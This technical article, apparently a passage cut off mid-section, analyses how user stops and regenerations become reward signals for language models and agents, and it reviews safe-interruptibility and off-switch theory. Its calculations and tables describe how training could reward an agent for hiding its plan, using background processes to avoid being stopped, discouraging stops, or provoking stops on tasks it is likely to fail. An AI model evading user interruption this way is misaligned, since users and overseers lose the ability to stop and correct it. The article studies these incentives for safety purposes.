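# User stops, cancelled runs and regenerations as training signals for language models

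## What users do when they stop a model, and how it can become training data

Users of chat models and AI agents can stop a response early, or discard it and ask for another. The companies that run these products can log each of these actions and train later versions of the model on the logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from its collection of real coding sessions. A user asked a coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) to update a README, the text file that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted it and sent the original request again, word for word.

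A developer might train on that record by lowering the model's score whenever a user interrupts, hoping the model learns to edit the README when asked to. But the score would improve just as much if the agent ran the same installation faster than anyone could react, or moved it to a background step that the user does not watch. A change that makes stops rarer without removing what led users to stop is called *stop avoidance*. The README record is equally consistent with learning to follow the request and learning to avoid stops. Which one training favours depends on how the developer turns the record into a training signal, and on what the model can do to affect whether a stop happens.

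### The acts and the traces they leave

A *stop* is when a user ends an answer or an agent run before the model has finished. In a chat window, the user clicks a button and the text breaks off mid-sentence. When a user cancels an agent's run, the agent may already have changed files or sent data over the network. A *regeneration* is a request for a new answer to the same prompt, usually made after the first answer is complete, though a user can also make it while that answer is still appearing. Stops and regenerations are *implicit feedback*, which is information about quality that developers infer from what users do rather than from ratings they give on request. Developers want it because people seldom volunteer an opinion. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users gave a heart reaction to only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot.

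A log of a stop click can hold the prompt, the partial answer, the number of seconds before the click, and the user's next message, if any. A log of a regeneration can hold both answers and show which one the user continued from. Agent logs can be more detailed. For example, Anthropic documents the records that customers of its coding agent, Claude Code, can export to their own monitoring systems. These include a timestamp for each event, a duration and a success flag for each completed tool call (a command, a file edit, a search), and an identifier that links them all to the prompt that triggered them. Because this telemetry is for customers, it shows what a developer can record but isn't evidence of what Anthropic trains on.

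Small differences in how a tool logs stops can affect what the records mean as training data. Claude Code records two kinds of rejection, one for users who answer "No" to a permission request and one for users who dismiss the request without answering. In some kinds of session, the second kind also includes users who interrupted the whole turn while a request was pending. Earlier versions logged the same interruption as a "No", so anyone who trained on records from both periods would be mixing two meanings under one label. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documentation, the company's coding agent Codex closes a turn with the same event whether the model finished or the user interrupted, and only a status field distinguishes the two.

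A stop can also become part of the model's input. OpenAI fixed a fault in Codex by adding a hidden message to the conversation history when a user interrupts a turn. Without that message, the model had no indication on the next turn that the earlier work had ended early, and might resume or repeat it, for instance by opening the same pull request twice. A model trained on transcripts that include these messages can learn to behave differently after a stop.

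The most useful thing a log can add is probably whether the user kept the work. Baumann and colleagues link each session to the code the developer finally committed, so they can trace which of the agent's lines survived. This method is less useful for studying stops, because if a user abandons the agent's output entirely, nobody commits the session log and the session never enters the dataset.

None of these logs record why the user stopped the model. The Codex record of an aborted turn has a "reason" field alongside the start time, end time and duration, according to the third-party documentation in codex_sdk's *Codex.Events.TurnAborted*. But the value in OpenAI's own code for this case is "Interrupted", which doesn't explain the user's motive. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to infer the motives behind a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Privacy limits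 prevented the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand. Claude attributed 7% of the interruptions to users having received enough help to continue alone. A developer who scored those stops as failures would penalise the agent for doing its job. In the README case, the repeated request makes the motive fairly plain. If the user had just closed the terminal, the record would look the same as that of someone who had to leave for an unrelated reason.

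### The vocabulary of training

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. This makes the model a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action or text a probability. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers used to compute them.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the shift follows a *reward*, a number that the developer attaches to an answer or a run and that training tries to raise. Many methods compare this number with a *baseline*, the average reward. For an output y to a prompt x, the basic update moves the weights in the direction

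(r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where r is the reward, b the baseline, and π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives to y; the symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a change of weights raises that log-probability fastest. Outputs above the baseline become more likely and outputs below it less likely. It follows that a reward of zero is neutral only when the average is zero too. If most runs earn something, a stopped run that earns nothing gets pushed down.

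Users react only to the outputs they see, but training needs scores for many new ones. To supply these scores, the developer trains a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the reward of an answer or run. A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to use these pairs, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a separate reward model.

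*On-policy data* comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. Older logs record users' reactions to habits the current version may have lost, and they miss any habits it has picked up since. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives this as one reason Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, aims to produce a new version of its coding model about every five hours.

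### From the click to the new model

The README interruption would pass through roughly six stages on its way into a model's weights.

1. The user interrupts. The software closes the turn and stores the partial run, with its times and tool calls.

2. A rule or another model gives the event a label. The rule can be very blunt. For a companion-chat app, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, gave a reply the label 0 if the user had regenerated it at least once and 1 otherwise. In another variant they gave 0 to the last reply of every conversation, so that a user who said good night and went to bed had marked a failure. A finer method reads the next message. Chugh, Mone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics*, propose that a language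 model sort it into a "refinement", an attempt to repair a bad response and so a negative signal, or a "follow-up", which counts as positive. The README user's repeated request would presumably land among the refinements.

3. The developer filters the labelled records, to remove bots, private data and examples that would teach the wrong thing. The last of these is hard. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, and Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes marked valid refusals down. They tried to filter out the offending examples with a small safety classifier, saw only marginal gains, and left the data largely as it was.

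4. The label becomes a reward or half of a pair. It seldom stands alone: Han and colleagues gave the user signal a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, beside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

5. Training updates the weights, often with a penalty for straying far from the starting model.

6. The developer tests the new version and releases it. Users react to its behaviour, and their stops fill the next log.

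Because a stop doesn't include the user's reason, somebody has to assign it a meaning before the optimiser can use it, and the optimiser can't detect a wrong label. Automated judges can also have an assumption about stops built into their instructions. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate how well each session had gone, and told it to count an abrupt stop as a negative sign and weigh the ending heavily. They offer such ratings as a possible training signal for reward models, but advise validating the labels first.

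### How a stop enters the training signal

The simplest method is a direct penalty, in which the developer writes a reward function that subtracts, say, one point when a user stops the model. This doesn't require a second model or a second answer, but it treats the README user and the user who had enough help the same way.

A stop or a regeneration can also supply the rejected half of a preference pair. *Feedback Surfaces That Actually Train Your Model* (tianpan.co, 2026), a practitioner's blog post, recommends treating a regenerated answer's original version as rejected and the new version, if the user accepts it, as chosen. The post reports no experiment, and it assumes that the user thought the first answer was wrong, when they may only have wanted more ideas. An edit is better evidence because the changed words show what the user objected to. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models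 using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) builds pairs from a model's text and the user's edited version, assuming only that the edit is an improvement. A stop alone leaves a partial answer and nothing to compare it with, so the developer has to obtain a preferred answer another way and risks comparing a fragment with a complete text.

The README case looks like an almost ideal pair because the user sent the identical request twice. Even this pair is not an exact match, since the second run began with the interruption in its history and possibly with some of the unwanted software already installed on the machine.

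A reward model trained on stops learns which texts tend to precede them, and then applies what it learned to score texts that nobody stopped. Irvine and colleagues used their reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several replies drafted by the chatbot, without changing the chatbot's weights. Han and colleagues used theirs to train the policy itself. They fitted it to a million examples, in which they raised the share of hearts to 10%, and they list "whether a user continues the conversation" among the other signals that could replace hearts. They also propose using the score to decide which versions to release. If the score were based on stops, this would select for versions that users stop less, even if stops were never used to update the weights.

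In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), a reward model that drew on users' mouse movements and gaze predicted their preferences with 64% accuracy, compared with 55% for one based on the text. The data came from only 59 crowd workers, but the result suggests that a reward model based only on text misses much of what made users react.

Finally, the developer can delete stopped runs as incomplete, but this can bias training. If failed runs that finish get a low reward while failed runs that users stop are removed from the data, training does not discourage whatever led to the stop. Jackson and colleagues met this problem with invalid tool calls. Their pipeline threw out examples containing them, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Deleting stopped runs could similarly teach a model to get itself stopped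 when it is likely to fail.

### Single answers and long runs

A chat answer usually gets one score. If the user stops it in the third paragraph, the developer scores the text written so far. An agent run may involve hundreds of steps, with rewards given along the way or at the end, when the tests pass or the user keeps the code. Stopping an agent run therefore also removes any rewards it would have received later.

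Suppose an agent earns one point for each of five subtasks, and a user stops it after the second. The run scores 2. If the average run scores 4, the training update makes this run less likely, even though the developer never mentioned stops in the reward function and may not have thought about them. The update would be the same if the user had stopped the agent only to finish the job by hand.

In its account of training the Composer 2.5 model, Cursor notes that credit assignment (working out which actions earned the reward) gets harder as single runs stretch to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the whole run gets one score, the basic update makes either every step more likely or every step less likely. A low score for an agent that read the right files, planned the right edit and then typed one bad install command would make all three actions less likely. The timing of the stop only partly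 helps to locate the mistake, since users may notice it many steps after the agent made it.

An agent also has more ways to affect whether the user stops it. The writer of a chat answer can change its length, tone and opening, while an agent can choose the order of its steps, what it reports while it works, and whether it asks before it acts. Some of those choices help the user. Asking before installing software would have spared the README user an interruption, but a developer who looked only at the stop rate could not tell whether the agent had learned to ask first or to hide its installations.

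## What different ways of scoring a stop reward: a calculation

A developer who has logged the README interruption has to decide how to score it. They can subtract points for the stop, give the run zero, delete the run, or make it the rejected half of a preference pair. If we make an assumption about when users stop a run, we can use simple arithmetic to work out which behaviour each option favours. We would need experiments to find out whether a real model would adopt that behaviour.

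### The update

The basic update, called the policy gradient, moves the weights in proportion to (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x). This makes a run more likely if it scored above the baseline and less likely if it scored below. Over many runs, these changes add up to a step towards a higher average reward. The formula includes the run's score and probability, but not how the run earned that score. If a correct README edit and an unnoticed installation both finish and earn +1, the update makes both more likely.

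One way to get a baseline is to sample a group of runs for each task and compare each run with the others, as Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. This is practical in a simulated environment, but a live user usually sees one run per request. A developer who trains on live stops will therefore probably have to take the baseline from other tasks or from a model's prediction.

The update depends on rewards only through the difference r − b. Adding the same number to every reward raises the average, b, by that number too, so the update doesn't change. Doubling every reward doubles the size of the step but doesn't change its direction.

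### A penalty and a zero

The numbers in this example are invented. In 20% of its tasks, an agent plans work that the user doesn't want. One version of the agent shows its plan before acting. Users read the plan and stop every unwanted run, and they also stop 5% of the other runs for reasons unrelated to the plan. A second version hides its plan. Users stop only half of the unwanted runs, because they don't notice the rest in time, and they still stop 5% of the other runs.

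In 100 tasks, users stop the agent that shows its plan 24 times (20 + 4) and the agent that hides its plan 14 times (10 + 4). Suppose the developer gives +1 for a finished run and −1 for a stop. The average reward per task is then 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52 for the agent that shows its plan and 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72 for the agent that hides it.

Now suppose the real value to the user is +1 for finished work they wanted, −3 for finished work they didn't want and have to undo, and 0 for a stopped run. In 100 tasks, the agent that shows its plan finishes 76 wanted tasks and no unwanted ones, so it is worth 0.76 per task. The agent that hides its plan finishes the same 76 wanted tasks and 10 unwanted ones, so it is worth 0.76 − 0.30 = 0.46 per task. The ranking would be the same with any negative value in place of −3, because both agents finish the same wanted tasks.

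Suppose a model does 100 tasks and shows its plan in half of them. Of the 50 runs with a visible plan, 38 finish and users stop 12. Of the 50 with a hidden plan, 43 finish and users stop 7. If a finished run scores +1 and a stopped run −1, the average reward is 0.62. The update subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.38 for each finished run and −1.62 for each stopped run. The total is 38 × 0.38 − 12 × 1.62 = −5 for runs that show the plan and +5 for runs that hide it. The model therefore becomes a little more likely to hide its plan, and the next batch of data moves it further the same way.

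Comparing runs only with others on the same task, as Cursor does, wouldn't help. On tasks where the planned work is wanted, users stop both versions equally often, so neither gains on average. All the pressure towards hiding would come from tasks where the planned work is unwanted, which is where the user's ability to stop the agent matters most.

Giving a stopped run zero instead of a penalty still rewards hiding the plan. Showing the plan then earns 0.76 and hiding it earns 0.86, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.10. Doubling scores of +1 and 0 and then subtracting one gives +1 and −1, and the update ignores the subtraction. In this example, the penalty therefore pushes the model in the same direction as the zero, but twice as hard.

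More generally, if a finished run scores F and a stopped run scores S, the gain from hiding is (F − S) × 0.10. The gain is zero only when S equals F, and then the stop has no effect on training.

Even the size of the penalty can make no difference, because some training methods divide each run's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. Take eight equally correct runs, one of which a simulated user stopped. After the division, the stopped run gets a push of about −2.6 and each of the others about +0.4, whether the penalty was 0.1 or 0.01. A penalty that the developer meant to be slight would therefore have a strong effect. Cursor leaves out this division because it hugely magnifies small differences in behaviour when every run in a group is equally correct.

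The same scores reward better work too. Suppose a third version of the agent shows its plan and has learned to plan unwanted work less often, in only 10% of tasks. Users stop it in those tasks and in 5% of the rest, or 14.5% of all tasks.

| Version of the agent | Share of runs stopped | Average score, stop = −1 | Average score, stop = 0 | Real value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows its plan | 24% | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
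| Hides its plan | 14% | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Shows its plan, half as much unwanted work | 14.5% | 0.71 | 0.855 | 0.855 |

Halving the mistakes earns almost the same score as halving the chance that the user notices them, though halving the mistakes is worth nearly twice as much to the user. Training on stops could therefore well improve the work. The model would first learn whichever change is easier to reach, and moving a command to a background process may be a smaller change than working out what the user meant. An agent that makes half as many mistakes could still gain by hiding its plan, but only half as much, because it has half as many unwanted plans to hide.

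The ranking depends on how users respond to an agent that hides things. If they grew suspicious and stopped more than 17.5% of its wanted runs, instead of 5%, hiding would score worse than showing. Some users may well do this. Others may stop watching, which would make the advantage of hiding larger than in the table.

### Deleting the run

Deleting a stopped run has the same effect as scoring it at the baseline. A deleted run adds nothing to the update, and neither does a run scored at the baseline, because r − b is zero. Whether that score is generous or harsh depends on what the run would have scored if it had finished.

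Suppose finished runs in the example still score +1, and the developer uses a baseline of 0.6 that comes from a wider mix of tasks. Each finished run gets a push of +0.4, and each stopped run gets none. The average push is 0.76 × 0.4 = 0.304 for showing the plan and 0.86 × 0.4 = 0.344 for hiding it. Training still favors hiding because more of those runs finish. If the developer computed the baseline from the finished runs alone, it would be 1, so every push would be zero and training would no longer favor hiding. But real finished runs differ in quality, so some would still score above the baseline and some below.

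An agent that is likely to fail has the opposite incentive. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, the baseline is 0.6, and the agent has a 30% chance of success on a hard task. Finishing gives an average push of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, while being stopped gives zero. The agent therefore gains by provoking a stop, perhaps by starting with something so plainly wrong that the user intervenes at once. The broken tool calls that Jackson and colleagues found in Composer are a real example of an agent gaining from having its runs discarded, although the pipeline discarded those runs without a user stopping them.

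Developers face a similar choice with runs that exceed the maximum length, and some leave them out of the update. Cursor reports that other groups have had mixed results with this practice, and that in one study output length grew too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit at small scale and kept the over-long runs in. The growth in length would fit the calculation, since a failing run that exceeds the limit doesn't receive a low score.

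Deletion can also distort what an agent learns about the world. The post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a small numerical example. An agent chooses between action a, worth 1/3 on average, and action b, worth 1/2 (the post also discounts both by the same factor for delay). After action a, the run can go well or badly. Whenever it goes badly, someone interrupts, and the developer deletes the whole episode. The remaining records contain only the good outcomes of a, so the action appears to be worth 2/3. The agent therefore prefers a, the worse action, and gets interrupted more often. More data doesn't remove the error, because the developer deletes every new bad outcome too.

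For a coding agent, *a* might be a quick fix that sometimes breaks the build. If users always stop the agent when the build breaks, and the developer always discards those runs, the only quick fixes in the training data will be the ones that worked.

### The rejected half of a pair

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward to set. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train the model to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

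L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

In this formula, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference model π_ref is usually the model as it was before this training, and β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from it. Each log ratio measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began, and the loss falls as the preferred answer's log ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's. Each update raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

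*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) restates the result that lets the log ratios stand in for rewards. For a given reward r, the policy that best balances reward against staying close to the reference model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). The two probabilities therefore determine the reward, up to a constant shared by all answers to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that such a constant changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. Only differences within a pair count, so a stop cannot have a neutral score here if it makes a run the rejected half of a pair, because that marks the run as worse than the other half.

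Suppose a developer runs both agents on each of 1,000 tasks. Whenever one run finishes and the user stops the other, the developer marks the finished run as better. On the 200 tasks with unwanted work, users stop every run with a visible plan, but 100 runs with a hidden plan finish. The agent that hides its plan therefore wins 100 pairs and loses none. On the other 800 tasks, random stops produce 38 pairs in favour of each agent. In total, the agent that hides its plan wins 138 of 176 pairs, or 78%.

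If training treats showing and hiding as two possible outputs, then by the time it converges it has multiplied the odds of hiding by a factor that depends on β. At β = 1 the factor is 138/38, or about 3.6. At β = 0.5 it is the square of that, about 13. A lower β lets the model move further from its starting point, so the same pairs produce more hiding.

One advantage of pairs is that the developer can choose what differs between the two halves. Suppose the user stops a run with a visible plan to install software, asks again, and accepts a second run with a visible plan to edit the README. Because both runs showed their plans, training on the pair should mainly lower the probability of the unwanted installation, with little effect on how often the model shows plans. If two answers to the same prompt begin with identical text, the terms for that text cancel exactly, and the whole difference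 comes from the text that follows. However, separate attempts rarely share much text, and in the README example the second run also had the interruption in its history.

Even well-matched pairs miss unwanted work that the user never noticed, because without a stop there is no rejected half. If the user appears to accept the run, it may even enter the data as the preferred half.

### What lowers the stop rate

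Several kinds of behaviour would reduce the number of stops. All the scores above reward these behaviours whenever a finished run scores better than a stopped one, but a model that writes a single answer can use only some of them.

| Behaviour | In a single answer | In a long run |
|---|---|---|
| Better work | Answering the question that the user asked | Following the request, asking before a doubtful step |
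| Hidden steps | Leaving out doubts and assumptions | Background processes, vague progress reports, changes buried among routine ones |
| Acting before the user can react | Hardly possible, since text changes nothing until someone uses it | Making the risky change first, or very quickly |
| Shorter or more agreeable output | Cutting detail, avoiding unwelcome content | Doing a smaller job than the user asked for, cheerful progress reports |
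| Discouraging the stop | Keeping the useful part for the end | Warning that a stop would corrupt files, starting work that is costly to leave half done |

Length affects the score even if users stop at random. If a user has a 1% chance of stopping a run at each step, a run of 100 steps finishes 37% of the time and a run of 50 steps 61% of the time. The shorter run scores better on average, even when the task needed all 100 steps. Sometimes developers want to favor shorter runs. Cursor already subtracts points for length, using a formula that subtracts less for each further step as a run gets longer. A stop signal would add a second length penalty, and the developer wouldn't control its size.

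Users are also more likely to stop a chat model's answer early if the fact they need is in the first line than if it is in the last. Whether a stop is scored as a penalty or as zero, putting the fact last therefore scores higher, even though it is less helpful. The same problem arises with the users in Anthropic's data who interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can respond to a supervisor who overrides its actions. The agent can steer its surroundings into a state where the supervisor interferes less, for instance by hiding or by disabling an off switch, or it can choose an immediate action that doesn't trigger the override. This distinction helps explain why long runs give a model more room to avoid being stopped. A single answer mostly allows the second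 response, such as using a softer phrase or omitting a caveat. A coding agent with access to a computer can do both, because it can set up a background process at step 10 that keeps the user from noticing what happens at step 40. Long conversations fall in between. The model has no tools, but what it writes early on can affect how closely the user reads later.

The update can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, so no score can reward hiding a step if no run ever hides one. In the simulated world of *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent that a human interrupted during training learned to go out of its way to disable the stop button. Such an agent would take longer to learn this if the button were farther away. Today's coding agents already use background processes for good reasons, so a score could reward runs that hide steps this way.

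### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gave the problem its standard definition. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, even after several interruptions, it learns to behave optimally on the assumption that nobody will ever interrupt it again. It should learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. An agent that gets itself stopped on hard tasks therefore fails the definition, as does one that hides its plan to avoid being stopped.

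The formal version describes an interruption as a temporary change in what the agent does. After a history h, a function I(h), with values from 0 to 1, assesses whether an interruption should begin, for example because an operator's stop signal has arrived. A number θ between 0 and 1 limits how often the interruption then takes effect, and π_INT is the rule that the agent follows when it does, such as "stop moving". Both I and θ are part of the agent: they describe how it responds to a signal, not how likely a human is to send one. An agent with its own policy π then behaves according to

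INT_θ(π)(a | h) = θ·I(h)·π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a | h)

The policy π is safely interruptible if it meets the following condition for every possible I and π_INT. The agent learns while people interrupt it, with θ rising towards 1 over time. As time passes, the reward it would collect if interruptions stopped and it followed π from then on must approach the reward of the best possible policy from the same point. θ stays below 1 because an agent that always obeys in some situation might never find out what its own choices lead to there.

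Leaving out the penalty for a stop doesn't secure this property, as Orseau and Armstrong show with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors, or 1 for going outside and carrying a box in. Carrying is the more valuable job, so the rewards are right for the task. But it rains half the time, and then a human shuts the robot down outside and carries it back in. The shutdown scores 0, with nothing subtracted. Going outside is now worth 0.5 on average, which is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Losing the reward that would have followed has the same effect as a penalty. The agent that hides its plan gains in the same way when a stop scores zero, because 10 more runs in every 100 avoid a stop and earn +1.

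The bias can also outlast the interruptions. In a second example from the same paper, an agent can keep taking a safe action that gives a reward of 0.9 each time, or follow a route that gives 1 at each step but passes through a place where a human may force it to take a step with no reward. Without interruptions, the route is worth 2 in total, after discounting for delay, and the safe action 1.8. If the human forces the agent at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75. An agent that maximises reward under interruption then never enters that place again, so the human no longer interrupts it. Even if the human stopped interrupting for good, the agent's policy would still be worth 0.2 less than the best one.

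Some learning methods escape this bias. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each situation, and updates the estimate from the reward just received plus the value of the best action available next, even if a human then forces a different action. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the value of the action the agent takes next, forced or not, so interruptions affect its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa isn't, though a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They leave open whether the same is possible for methods that adjust a policy directly, which include the policy-gradient methods used on language models.

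Langlois and Everitt prove that any method that searches for the policy with the highest total reward will take overrides into account, and will therefore have any resulting incentive to avoid them. They also tested REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, in one small environment, where it behaved differently from all the other methods they studied. They left a precise account of its behaviour to later work.

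That uncertainty concerns cases in which a human replaces the agent's action with another and learning continues. A user stop is simpler, because the log contains the tokens the model chose and then the run ends. The update treats the stop as part of the environment and pushes the model toward higher average reward with stops included. Q-learning wouldn't be protected here either if the developer recorded a stop as the natural end of the task, with no further reward. It would learn that such tasks end early and would favor actions that avoid the stops. Ways to score the missing remainder of a run are covered with the remedies.

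Orseau and Armstrong's definition also assumes that the designer has already written a correct reward function, so an interruption can only disturb the learning. This assumption suits the robot better than it suits a chat model. The README user interrupted because the agent was doing the wrong job, and an agent that learned nothing from this would start installing software again the next day.

### When one agent learns from another's interruptions

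Making each agent safely interruptible individually may not be enough when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with two self-driving cars on a narrow, endless road in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Adam is in the front car and Bob is in the one behind, which can't overtake. Each car gets a reward for driving fast and a small negative reward for following too closely. Without interruptions, the cars learn to drive fast with a large gap between them.

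Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. Bob never interrupts his car. But Adam doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him, because they might collide. Bob's car therefore earns more by driving too close, since avoiding the slowdowns outweighs the small negative reward. Adam's brake still works, but he is now afraid to use it even when he would want to, such as on a snowy road. Bob's car learned to suppress interruptions only from what happened when Adam braked.

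Something similar could happen with a deployed language model, where one set of weights learns from everyone's sessions. If careful users stop the agent often and training makes it harder to stop, users who never stopped it also receive the changed model. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that Adam might brake maliciously, to teach Bob's car something dangerous. A group of users could manipulate a language model's training in a similar way by deliberately stopping the agent whenever it did a particular thing.

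Because each car's best policy depends on what the other does, the paper replaces Orseau and Armstrong's test of optimality with a test of each learning step. Agents must still explore everything, and the next estimate must not depend on how likely interruptions are, given the situation, the action taken and the current estimates. Agents that can see everyone's actions pass this test with Q-learning, because they can tell Adam's braking from a change in the road. Agents that see only their own actions fail, because the same action brings a high reward on one occasion and a low one on another, and they can't tell that someone interrupted their neighbour.

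For agents that see only their own actions, El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that deleting interrupted steps works under two conditions. Every agent must receive a signal when any of them is interrupted, and the chance of an interruption may depend on the situation and the action but not on the action's outcome. A stop button can easily send the signal, but the second condition is harder to meet. The README user objected to the agent's choice of command, which the condition allows. But a user who lets a command run and stops the agent when errors appear is reacting to the outcome, and deleting those steps would make the command look more reliable than it is.

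The proof also applies only to agents that keep a separate estimate of value for each action. If a developer deletes some records of an action without regard to how it turned out, the average of the rest stays the same, and so does the estimate. In a policy-gradient update, however, each remaining record contributes separately, so a behaviour whose records are deleted less often contributes more to the update, even if each of its finished runs is worth the same as those of other behaviours.

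## A stop as information about what the user wants

The README user's stop showed that the user didn't want software installed, but a safely interruptible agent would learn nothing from it. In a rival line of theory, a stop is evidence about the user's wishes, so an agent that aims to satisfy those wishes but is unsure what they are has a reason to leave the user free to stop it. If models trained on stops worked like that agent, they would usually gain nothing by hiding their plans.

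### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this idea as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, which is worth 0, or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff is the same as the human's.

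Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 on average. If the robot waits, an informed human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. The difference of 0.8 is the expected harm the off switch prevents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot considers both a positive and a negative U possible. Even a very confident robot gains from waiting, though it gains less. If the action is good with probability 0.95, acting at once is worth 1.8 and waiting is worth 1.9.

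In the earlier calculation, training on stops favoured the coding agent that hid its plan. A robot with the off-switch game's payoffs would show its plan, because unwanted work lowers its payoff by 2 whether or not the user notices.

### Evidence and cost

The argument fails if stops are unrelated to the quality of the action. Suppose something switches the robot off at random half the time. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the robot does better by acting at once. Such a stop prevents an action that was worth something on average and gives the robot no information in return.

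Real users fall somewhere between the informed human and the lightning. Let the user make the wrong decision with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

1.2 × (1 − p) − 0.8 × p = 1.2 − 2p

which beats acting at once only while p is below 0.4. At p = 0.5 the user is tossing a coin, and the value is 0.2 again. The threshold of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot should wait for as long as the user makes fewer mistakes than it would. A robot that is 95% sure should wait only for a user who errs less than 5% of the time, so the conclusion depends heavily on how often users stop good work, a question for the logs of real use.

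Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula that separates the two sides of a stop. It assumes that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, E is the average over the robot's belief, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's overrulings depend on U rather than coming at random. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow U. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrulings were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern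 of human error, and shows that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in simulations that a robot produces less value for the human when it is more uncertain about what the human wants than the evidence warrants, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. A developer who tried to secure deference by making the robot very unsure would therefore also make it less useful.

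*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes the other extreme, an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in being overruled. The human's power to intervene lowers this agent's expected success at almost any goal, including a benevolent one. Clark accepts that the same power raises expected success when the agent is uncertain of its goal, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is reasonably rational.

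These conditions are hard to meet. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant that may book a hotel for a user called Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Alice says no when the value is negative. But if the assistant mishears "yes" as "no", or the reverse, with probability p, asking is worth only 40.5 − 41p, so mishearing 2% of answers makes asking the worse option. A coding agent that can't tell whether a user objected or just closed their laptop has the same difficulty, probably with a much higher error rate.

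Neth also questions whether an agent will value information at all. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can have reason to avoid information, because it might mislead them. Agents that aren't certain they will update their beliefs correctly can also have reason to avoid it, and exact updating takes too much computation in the general case.

Even a perfectly rational user may know too little to judge whether to stop the AI. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows, and finds that an agent playing optimally then sometimes avoids shutdown. For example, a coding agent that has read the whole project may have good evidence that an alarming command is harmless, while the user sees only the command. Avoiding the stop then benefits the user if the agent's evidence is right, but the user can't easily check whether it is.

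### What the user is choosing between

To learn from a stop, an agent needs a model of how the user's wishes lead to it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat switching a robot off as a choice between two runs. In one, the robot halts and stays where it is until the time is up. In the other, it carries on with what it was going to do. If r is the reward that the human has in mind, the probability of a stop is

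P(stop | r) = exp(β · r(halt)) / [exp(β · r(halt)) + exp(β · r(carry on))]

The number β (unrelated to the β in DPO) measures how reliably the human picks the better run. At β = 0 the human stops at random, so a stop carries no information.

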